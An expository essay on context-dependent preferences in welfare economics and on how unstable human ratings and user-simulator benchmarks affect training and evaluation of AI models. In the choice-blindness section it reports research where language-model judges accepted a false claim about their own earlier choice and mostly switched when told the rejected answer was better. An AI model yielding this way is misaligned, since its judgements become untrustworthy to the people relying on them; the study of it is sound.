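Under P*, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when she could have had x. The student sometimes buys A and sometimes buys B when both are available, so P* doesn't rank them. She isn't indifferent, though, because after reading about battery life she would presumably still buy B even if A cost $10 less.

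P* can still rank other pairs. Suppose a reply can move her weight on lightness to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and she always buys the laptop with the highest total. Add a laptop A+, which is as light as A but scores 0.8 on battery life.

| Laptop | Total when lightness has a weight of 0.4 | Total when lightness has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| A+ | 0.84 | 0.86 |

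A+ has the highest total throughout the range, so she never buys A or B when A+ is available, and A+ ranks above both. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when choices follow this pattern, P* gives the same ranking as treating each frame as a separate person and calling one option better only if all those people agree. If replies could move her weight only between 0.5 and 0.6, A would have a higher total than B throughout that narrower range and would rank above it.

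P* is never circular. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above a third laptop, and the third laptop above A. If the student were offered only those three, she wouldn't choose A, because she never does when the third laptop is available. She wouldn't choose B, because A is available, or the third laptop, because B is. But she has to choose one, so the circle is impossible. An adviser who follows P* therefore can't drain her money through a cycle of trades, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's dealer could. The proof requires G to include the choice among all three, because choices between pairs can be circular.

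Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* makes as many distinctions as possible without overruling the person. A judge whose ranking put A above B would have to say that the student chose badly whenever she bought B with A on offer. P* never implies that a choice in G was bad.

As a result, more than one option can count as best. They imagine a man who chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Under P*, strawberry could be best because he picks it in every simple comparison, and taking nothing could be best because he picks that from the full range.

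### Which choices count as evidence

Excluding a frame can settle the student's case. If G leaves out every reply that opens with battery life, she never chooses B over A in the remaining situations, so A ranks above B. Leaving out the replies that open with weight reverses the ranking. The ranking then depends on the judge's reason for excluding one set of replies.

Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding situations in which the person misperceives the options, using evidence other than the choices themselves. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to rely on the choice he made after hearing both descriptions. They define a mistake as a choice in an excluded situation that conflicts with the person's choices in admissible ones. American visitors to Britain who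 look only to the left before stepping into the road are probably making such a mistake.

Both replies gave the student correct figures, so both seem admissible. But Bernheim and Rangel also allow a choice to be excluded when the person neglected important information, and each reply may have led her to neglect a feature. A judge could check by quizzing her on both machines after each reply. If she forgot the weights after reading about battery life but remembered everything after reading about weight, the judge would have a reason to exclude the battery reply. If she forgot something both times, neither choice would count, and the judge would have no basis for ranking A and B.

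Asking her which reply she would rather be judged by doesn't resolve the conflict, because her answer is another choice in another situation. The judge would need a reason to give that choice priority, and asking her again would raise the same problem. Counting her choices doesn't resolve the conflict either. If she bought A after seven replies out of ten, someone could change the proportion by writing more replies about battery life, and the rarest kind of reply might be the one that explains the machines best.

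A judge must also separate the frame from the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else chooses for the person. If a parent buys the laptop for the student, it still weighs the same, so its weight is part of the option. The order in which the student would have read about the laptops no longer matters, so that order is part of the frame.

### What she would choose with perfect reasoning

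In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend presenting options in ways that lead people to better choices without removing any option. They describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find the same idea in much of behavioural economics. In this approach, an evaluator treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses the resulting "purified" preferences as the standard.

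This works well when the options have an objective ranking. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. But students in one experiment valued a coffee mug at $7.12 when asked to sell it and at $3.12 when asked to choose between the mug and money. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to double its price, but we can't tell from that which price is the mistake.

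Infante and colleagues test purification with an imaginary customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and perfect reasoning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. SuperReasoner knows how much better the fruit is for his health and how much more he would enjoy the cake.
2. To rank them, he must weigh health against enjoyment, and no known rule of reasoning guarantees a unique answer.
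3. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he still feels drawn to whichever item is more prominent.
4. Acting on that feeling breaks no rule of reasoning, so his choice can depend on the display, as Joe's does.

If SuperReasoner must have a complete ranking, he can fill the gap arbitrarily, but then we have no reason to attribute the result to Joe. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with settled preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They also reject the idea that slow, deliberate thinking is this inner agent, because nobody has shown that it can produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

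The student's case has the same structure. With perfect reasoning, she would know the exact weights and running times, and might learn that her lecture halls have plenty of sockets, which would favour A. If she learned nothing like that, she would still have to trade 600 grams against seven hours, and could follow the emphasis of either reply without making an error.

People can resolve such conflicts by reflection, but they might reach different answers depending on how they reflect. The statistician Leonard Savage found that two of his preferences contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. He rewrote the options as lotteries with 100 tickets and saw that, within each pair, 89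 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he chose. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offered the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure sum, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he could resolve the conflict this way, but see no reason to think it was the only correct way.

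The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. When someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, we can say without any theory of how her mind works that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in their response, *On the Econ within* (2016), that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

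Hausman's example works because the woman's aims and regrets all favour fruit. If the student had mentioned a bad back, similar reasoning would favour A. Without such a fact, a defender of purification can't settle the question by looking for the smallest change that would make the student's attitudes consistent, because giving up her choice of A is as small a change as giving up her choice of B.

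The objection doesn't mean that every effect of wording is reasonable. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, accepts that it is irrational to prefer a treatment described as curing 80% of patients to the same treatment described as failing to cure 20%, but argues that it is not irrational to lack a complete and stable ranking. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's book on the subject, calls the critique of purified preferences powerful. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* also rejects purified preferences as a standard, because people construct preferences when they face a choice, but it defends another way of identifying bad choices.

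Infante and colleagues allow a more modest procedure, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment may need to give every job-seeker one home address, although some have two and some have none. The economist can assign an address without claiming that the person really lives there. Similarly, a judge could give the student's preference for lightness a weight of 0.5, which makes A the right answer by 0.65 to 0.60. The score would then measure how well the outcome fits the judge's assumption, and a weight of 0.4 would make B the right answer.

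### Better off, as judged by whom?

Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". Sugden emphasises that this is meant to exclude the policy-maker's judgement. The student's own judgement is an attractive standard for the same reason, but she might make it before she reads the reply or after she buys the laptop.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case. Some people already have a clear preference and need help satisfying it, as a driver needs a map. Others want help with a self-control problem. In the third kind, people would be content with any of several outcomes, or their later preference depends on the nudge itself. The student's trade between weight and battery life is a case of the third kind.

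One such case concerns Thomas, who must decide whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor steers him. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sugden on this case. Sugden says he had taken the phrase "as judged by themselves" to refer to the preferences Thomas would have without reasoning errors, while Sunstein takes it to refer to what Thomas actually thinks afterwards. Sugden objects that, on Sunstein's reading, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision would make him better off by his own judgement, whether it steered him towards the operation or away from it.

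If a person's judgement changes with the frame, it can't be the standard for choosing between frames. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a blog outline of the exchange, attributes this point to Sugden. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden also argues that Thaler and Sunstein's book persuades partly by switching between two interpretations of the title phrase. The student would be satisfied with A after one reply and with B after the other, so her satisfaction can't show that either reply served her better.

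For cases like Thomas's, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people typically select when they choose actively. If most well-informed students bought A, that would be some evidence that A is better for her. But she may differ from them, and whoever informed them had to decide which feature to mention first. A direct investigation might ask how often her battery dies or her shoulder aches. Those facts would be useful, but someone would still have to decide how many aches are as bad as one dead battery. Asking her how satisfied she is overall wouldn't solve this, because people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they are attending to at the time, as Infante and colleagues note.

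### Valuing what she could have chosen

In 2004, Sugden proposed an alternative called the opportunity criterion. It assesses what people are able to choose, whether or not their choices reveal a consistent preference. If one list of options contains everything on another list and more, it gives a person at least as much opportunity. This comparison doesn't rank two lists when each contains something the other lacks.

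In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes Sugden's larger aim as replacing the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A utilitarian advises a planner who wants to increase people's well-being, while a contractarian looks for arrangements the people could agree to. Infante and colleagues argue that if we think of citizens as employers and officials as their agents, the citizens may want the officials to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on context. Likewise, the student may realise that another reply would have led her to B and still want the assistant to order A, because that is what she picked.

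Both replies list the same two laptops at the same price, so they give her the same opportunity, and the judge has no reason to mark either down. The judge no longer has to identify her real preference, but also can't tell whether she got what she wanted. Judging by opportunity also seems to fit some requests badly. A user who asks for one recommendation may want the assistant to narrow the list, and the man facing thirty jams had more opportunity but bought none.

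The standards differ more clearly when the assistant controls which machines the student sees. Suppose it can also show her the 1.3 kg decoy, which runs for seven hours, and that she never picks it when she can have A. The table shows how a judge would assess three outcomes under each standard.

| Outcome | Bernheim and Rangel's P* | Purified preference | Her judgement afterwards | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
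| She sees A and B, and buys A | Acceptable, since B doesn't rank above A | No verdict unless a fact about her settles the trade | Right | Acceptable, since she could have had either |
| She sees only A, buys it and is pleased | Acceptable, for the same reason | No verdict, for the same reason | Right | Worse, since she couldn't choose B |
| She sees only the 1.3 kg laptop, buys it and is pleased | Wrong, since A ranks above it | Wrong, since A is lighter and runs for longer | Right | Worse, since she couldn't choose A or B |

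She is pleased with the 1.3 kg laptop because she doesn't know that A exists. A judge who relies on her satisfaction would have to show her A before asking if she is satisfied, and could then accept that she had changed her mind about the 1.3 kg laptop. Showing her B after she has bought A would be less informative, because her answer could again depend on which feature the judge mentioned first.

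## Do people's judgements of AI responses show the same effects?

Developers turn people's opinions of AI responses into numbers, both to train assistants and to test them. In RLHF, a person reads a request with two responses and picks the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each response a score, r, so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

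P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 75% of people choose A, the two scores should differ by about 1.1. If people split evenly, the scores should be equal. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Evaluators also use such comparisons to rank finished assistants, for example by counting how often each one wins.

The formula gives each response a single score, with no term for the wording of the question, what else was on the screen, or what the person was thinking about. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rating depends on all of these as well as on the person and the response. Projects usually collect each rating under one set of conditions, and nobody can tell from one rating how much those conditions affected it.

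### Four types of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types, including the non-attitudes and constructed preferences described earlier. The last column shows how many cases they assigned to each type in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies.

| Type | Where the rating comes from | What to do with it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because someone asked | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
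| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real value or taste, even if it is still forming | Train on it | 1 |

In each of the 44 cases, the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same message more than once, and the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could consider that answer balanced or evasive. A third person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

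People evidently give the same reply very different scores. The division into types is less certain because Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases themselves, mostly by a rule about whether the content gives a person anything to weigh. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that rule. They also selected cases for their inconsistent scores, so the counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

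Raters whose scores are stable may still be judging different qualities. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give a reply the same score every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference, and an average of their scores would mix the two qualities.

### Equivalent requests, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to an AI system is. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent and that the same people had rated. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

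| What both requests ask about | Raters | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to take an app apart to find its security flaws | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Three pairs are very few, and a single researcher judged them equivalent. The two Goldman Sachs requests ask different questions, one about executives in general and the other about the chief executive. They are similar mainly in being harmless, which leaves little room for their ratings to differ.

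The other two pairs have similar figures in the last column, but only the reactor pair shows the pattern of a framing effect. If wording pushes people in a particular direction, as it does in the disease problem, the average rating should move. It moved by 15 points for the reactor and by about one point for the app. About a fifth of raters changed their rating of the app requests substantially, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as they would if people had answered carelessly or at random.

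Even that result has another possible explanation. One reactor request mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, and the other mentions maximising power output. A rater could reasonably infer a more dangerous intention from the first, just as a patient can learn something from a doctor's choice of words.

### Explaining a choice that someone else made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which they preferred. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they often gave detailed, confident reasons. The researchers called this choice blindness.

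Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses and picked the better one in each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify their choice. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Wu then used language models, with some manual checks, to classify what each justification described:

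| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants may notice a swap without reporting it. Twenty participants, or 40%, showed some awareness of the swapping. Eleven objected at least once during the task, and nine described the swaps only in a questionnaire afterwards. Someone who suspects a technical fault, or who wants to finish and get paid, may carry on without objecting. In more than a third of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they still remembered what they had liked about it. The clearest evidence that people adopted the other response is therefore the 42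 justifications that described it, about a fifth of the total. Even those participants may only have been describing the text in front of them, since Wu did not ask anyone to choose again.

Wu argues that a rating platform would store the wrong label whether or not people noticed the swap, because it records only their labels. But in an ordinary project the label is the original click, and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that any labels are wrong, let alone 91% of them. It does show that an explanation given after a choice is weak evidence that the person had those reasons when choosing.

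It also suggests that many of the original choices were close. The pairs came from a published dataset that labels one response in each pair as preferred, and participants agreed with those labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People with little reason to prefer either response may well not notice when someone swaps them. The student who says the assistant's laptop was the one she had in mind could also have had little reason to prefer one laptop over another.

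Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead told thirteen of the models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time.

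### Changing the screen or the question

A rating interface can influence people's answers even when they know exactly what they are supposed to value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this with short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). The vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

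A person could compare two clips by asking which one earned more points or which one shows better decisions. Suppose two clips each start six moves from the goal and last five moves. (The clips are invented, but the points are those of the experiment.) In clip 1 the vehicle drives away from the goal and collects four coins. In clip 2 it drives straight towards the goal and collects nothing.

| | Points during the clip | Moves still needed | Best possible final total | Points lost through poor decisions |
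|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 11 | −1 + 50 − 11 = 38 | 6 |
| Clip 2 | −5 | 1 | −5 + 50 − 1 = 44 | 0 |

Clip 1 earned more points, but clip 2 shows better driving. Someone who compares the driving decisions would prefer clip 2, and an algorithm designed on the assumption that people compare points would misinterpret that choice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to use a particular method of comparison. They showed people the relevant totals, trained them in the method, or changed only the question on the screen. With the totals or the training, people's choices closely followed the intended method, although training did not always carry over to a new task, perhaps because people were tired. Changing the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some methods in some settings.

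They describe this as changing how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. That makes sense when the points are fixed in advance, because people have a stable standard and the interface affects how they apply it. People who rate chatbot responses aren't given fixed points. So if a rater picks one response when asked "Which is more helpful?" and the other when asked "Which would you rather receive?", we can't tell whether the questions revealed two aspects of one preference or created two preferences.

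Chatbot ratings also depend on what raters think the ratings are for. In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite these experiments and conclude that feedback on AI responses is better understood as a survey than as a measurement of stable preferences.

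### Criteria that people form while grading

A natural remedy is to have people write down their criteria before they see any responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that this is harder than it sounds. They watched nine professionals, all experienced with language models, build automatic checks for a system that identified the people and organisations mentioned in tweets. The participants graded the system's outputs as good or bad so that the software could choose checks that agreed with them.

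Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. One of them also gave two outputs bad grades, despite not thinking they were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The students in Ariely and colleagues' experiments similarly kept their later prices in line with their first.

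Participants who add a criterion may be discovering a preference they already had. Someone who had never thought about hashtags may have cared all along whether they appeared in the output, and only realised it on seeing one. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns is harder to explain that way, because participants seem to have lowered their standard to match what the system could do. Testing whether people discovered a preference or changed it would take an experiment like Tufano's, with different groups grading different outputs. Shankar and colleagues did not run one. They gave participants only 40 minutes with the tool, but they doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since new outputs could always prompt another change.

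*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) also found that people's criteria drifted. Ten experts and ten lay people wrote criteria for answers about nutrition or mathematics teaching after reading only the request, then revised them after reading three AI answers. Experts could draw on professional knowledge from the start, so a dietitian might specify limits on added sugar and a minimum amount of fibre before reading any answers. Lay people paid more attention to whether an answer was clear and practical. This fits Fischhoff's view that people have more settled answers to familiar questions.

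The groups' criteria became more alike after people read the answers, because everyone began to write about features that the answers contained. The answers may have reminded people of things they already cared about. But everyone read the same three answers, so the answers themselves could also have produced the agreement, just as bidders in each of Tufano's markets came to agree on a price. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

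Standards can also change between rounds of rating. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a system for generating research ideas that its developers had tuned to people's ratings from a first wave. They had to correct for changes in the raters' standards before they could tell whether the ideas in a second wave were better. Practice also does not necessarily make ratings more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbots' answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but did not clearly apply them better. They confused the criteria with one another, and some rewarded length and apparent effort over factual accuracy.

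Some designers of evaluation tools now treat drift in people's criteria as normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that require users to state their criteria in advance and presents one that derives scoring rules from examples. Its account of how people form criteria relies on Shankar and colleagues' finding, so it adds a design but no independent evidence.

### Does the variation average out?

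Many developers would accept most of these findings but reply that they don't matter much, because the random errors in individual ratings cancel out across a dataset of thousands.

The arithmetic supports them for random errors. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that one click in five, at random, records the opposite of what the person prefers. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of clicks favour A. The gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher, and this holds as long as fewer than half of the clicks are errors.

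Wu tested this by training reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced a small model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Developers who check only accuracy may therefore miss a large drop in the model's confidence. The results also suggest that larger models tolerate more noise.

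But unstable answers are unlikely to be spread evenly, because people waver most when two responses are close. Wu therefore also reversed the 30% of labels for which the reward model's scores were closest. The model trained on these labels disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when the same number of labels was reversed at random. This test is harsher than real raters would provide, because someone who can't decide between two responses will pick each about half the time, whereas reversing every close label trains the model on the opposite of what people said.

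Averaging also can't remove an influence that pushes all raters the same way. It dealt with the unstable ratings of the app requests but not with the gap between the two reactor requests. Raters on a project usually see the same instructions and the same screen, so any effect these have will be in all the labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the noise is lopsided. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much their ratings varied overall. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out inconsistent raters would thus make the pooled verdict stricter, and the paper reports that doing so reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

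That evidence is weaker than it looks. A careful rater who scores mild and serious requests on the same theme differently will count as inconsistent. The headline percentage is also uncertain. The appendix reports 17 reversed verdicts when only the consistent raters voted and 11 when only the inconsistent ones did, and the percentage may combine the two. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

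Averaging therefore works well against careless clicks but does little about influences that raters share. Few datasets contain the repeated and reworded questions needed to measure each.

### Rating for someone else

Most of these raters were judging responses to requests that weren't their own. Someone paid to compare two replies to the student's request doesn't know how far she walks between lectures, won't carry the laptop, and will never learn which machine would have suited her. People are most likely to construct a preference on the spot under these conditions. If 70 out of 100 raters favour the reply that recommends the lighter laptop, that is evidence of how raters weigh 600 grams against seven hours of battery, but at best indirect evidence of how the student does.

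Unlike the raters, the student knows her own circumstances and has to live with the result. But the people in PRISM scored replies in their own conversations, and some still gave the same reply very different scores. The student's judgement may be steadier than theirs, because people have less reason to care about a paid study than about a purchase. It is also a single judgement, so there is nothing to average, and she may have taken her criteria from the reply she is judging. Raters can match her judgement where the request is explicit, since anyone can see that a $1,300 machine costs more than $900.

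## How do benchmarks score an assistant while the user is still working out a want?

Developers can avoid relying on raters by having a user simulator, a program that is usually a language model, play the user in a benchmark. They invent the request and decide what the user wants, so they know the right answer and can score thousands of conversations automatically. In most such benchmarks, the simulated user leaves some wants out of the request but can state any of them when asked. That describes a student who forgot to mention how much battery life she would give up for a lighter laptop, but not one who has never thought about it.

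Five projects from 2026 drop this assumption. In three, the user can't express some wants until the assistant's reply brings them up. In the other two, the user changes the request partway through.

### When asking isn't enough

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models a shopper who doesn't know enough to have detailed preferences. For example, a first-time buyer of hiking boots can't say how deep a tread she wants if she doesn't know that depth affects which terrain she can walk on safely. The paper's model, CoPref, borrows three kinds of product feature from information economics.

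| Kind of feature | What the shopper lacks | What unlocks a preference | Laptop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | nothing | a question, an example or an explanation | price |
| Experience | a look at real options | an example | screen size |
| Credence | technical knowledge | an explanation | type of memory |

Each simulated shopper has a latent target, a hidden correct outcome that the benchmark assigns to its user and scores against. Here the target is one item in a catalogue, and the shopper prefers whatever value that item has for each feature. The shopper starts out aware of only a few features. CoPref makes the shopper aware of another when the assistant mentions it in a way that suits that kind of feature. Suppose the student's target is the 1.1 kg laptop, and weight is an experience feature for her. A question about weight won't make her aware of it, but an example that mentions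 weight will, and she will then want 1.1 kg.

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues recruited 25 people by word of mouth and had them imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. People who asked for examples then stated a preference 85% of the time, and those who asked for an explanation did so 75% of the time.

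This is reasonable evidence that a question alone often isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what the examples did, because Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as unlocked whenever someone typed one. A participant may have recognised an existing taste, formed a new one from the pictures, or typed something because the form asked again.

CoShop, the benchmark that uses this model, draws on the records of 100 real people who bought clothes from H&M, 100 who rated films and 100 who rated books. The target is the last item of clothing each person bought, or the last film or book they gave at least four stars out of five. The assistant talks to the simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, judging only by the features it has become aware of. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target, so it can fail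 by not finding the item, or by finding it but leaving the shopper unable to recognise it.

claude-sonnet-4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the target's features at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. Both the simulated shopper revealing less at the start and its inability to answer every question contribute to that drop. A comparison using gpt-5.2 isolates the effect of the shopper's inability to answer. The model succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question could reveal any feature, and 27.7% when some features could be revealed only through examples or explanations.

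None of the five models gave unprompted technical explanations, even though their instructions summarised the three kinds of feature. Some ended the conversation early, with gpt-5.2 doing so after two turns in 37% of cases. The models did show examples, but their descriptions mostly repeated features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced those descriptions with complete catalogue entries, gpt-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

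The benchmark has its own sources of error. Saracay and colleagues inferred each feature's kind only from the person's history. A feature counted as search if the person chose items with the target's value more often than expected from the catalogue, as experience if they chose them about as often as expected, and as credence if they chose them less often or the value was rare. By this rule, price was a search feature for only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers, and a book's author was a credence feature for every reader, though few readers need a technical explanation before they can name an author they like. The program that identified which feature a question referred to was right only 74% of the time, so assistants sometimes got no credit for a good question.

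### A tree of undiscovered wants

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, apply a similar idea to writing and drawing, and use the simulated user to train assistants as well as test them. They start from a finished work, such as a short story, and have a language model list the requirements it satisfies. The model then makes each requirement vaguer in steps, so that "includes a tabby cat" becomes "includes a cat", then "includes a pet", then "includes an animal". The requirements form trees with the vaguest at the top. The simulated user begins with a few of the vague ones and learns of more specific ones through this rule:

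I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {v in R(I(t)) : φ(r(t), v) = 1}

I(t) is the set of wants the user has discovered by turn t, and R(I(t)) is the set of undiscovered wants directly below them in the tree. For a want v, φ equals 1 if the assistant's reply r(t) asks about v directly or includes a draft that satisfies it. For example, a user who knows only that she wants an animal in her story discovers that she wants a pet when a draft includes a dog. If the assistant asks what type of pet she wants, she can't say, because she hasn't yet discovered that she wants a cat.

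Near misses also help the user discover a want. If the hidden want is a cat, each different pet in a reply adds 0.25 to a running total. When the total passes a random threshold between 0 and 1, the want moves one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. If the want is undiscovered and the threshold is 0.6, a reply that offers a dog and a rabbit brings the total to only 0.5, but a parrot in the next reply raises it to 0.75. The want is then emerging, so the user can hint at what is missing but can't yet name it.

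Each reply earns a reward for the wants it uncovers, minus a penalty for length. For most of the models they trained, the formula was:

reward = (number of newly discovered wants) − min(0.001 × max(0, length − 250), 1)

Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A 650-token reply that uncovers two wants scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and a 2,000-token reply that uncovers none scores −1. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a long reply that uncovers two wants scores higher than a short one that uncovers none.

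Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In creative writing, the best of the trained Qwen3-8B versions uncovered 45.2% of the wants, compared with 39.0% for the original model when instructed to help users explore. Both figures exclude wants that every model uncovered or that none did. In technical writing, the trained Llama-3.1-8B did no better than the original.

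They also tested the Qwen models on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with instructions. If each group had 25 people, as the percentages suggest, only one more person gave a high rating to the trained model than to the original. Some participants said the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking". The model may have identified something they already wanted, or they may have liked its suggestion and mistaken it for their own idea.

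The simulated user's wants only become more specific, so Kim and colleagues checked whether the same was true of the participants. Someone went back on an earlier preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for short writing tasks. But a participant who never backtracked might still have ended up with a different story if another model had made the suggestions.

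### Preferences that give way or appear late

The benchmark in *ACCORD* (2026) has 100 online shopping scenarios and 100 travel bookings. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference, which the benchmark calls preference dynamics:

- **Hard underspecification.** The user has a firm preference, such as a shoe size, and reveals it only when the assistant asks.
- **Soft underspecification.** The user has a preference but would accept an alternative. Someone who would like protein powder without genetically modified ingredients might be 4/10 satisfied with a powder that has them.
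- **Unachievable preference.** No available option satisfies the preference, and the user accepts a fallback after learning this. For example, a user who wants strawberry flavour might settle for vanilla.
- **Triggered preference.** The user has no such preference until the assistant presents the relevant information. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates decides she wants them when the assistant describes a shoe that has one.

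Triggered preferences come closest to constructed ones. The simulator's instructions list each one with the note "only reveal if mentioned". If the assistant asks a general question about the shoe's sole, the simulated runner deflects. She can say she wants a plate only after the assistant names it or shows her a shoe that has one.

If the assistant has bought or booked the right kind of thing, the outcome's score is the average credit across all the user's preferences. A stricter measure counts only outcomes that satisfy every preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, averaged about 0.76 in shopping and 0.81 in travel, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. The strict measure makes a fairly good assistant look poor because misses add up across preferences. An assistant that independently satisfied each of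 five preferences 76% of the time would satisfy all five only about 25% of the time.

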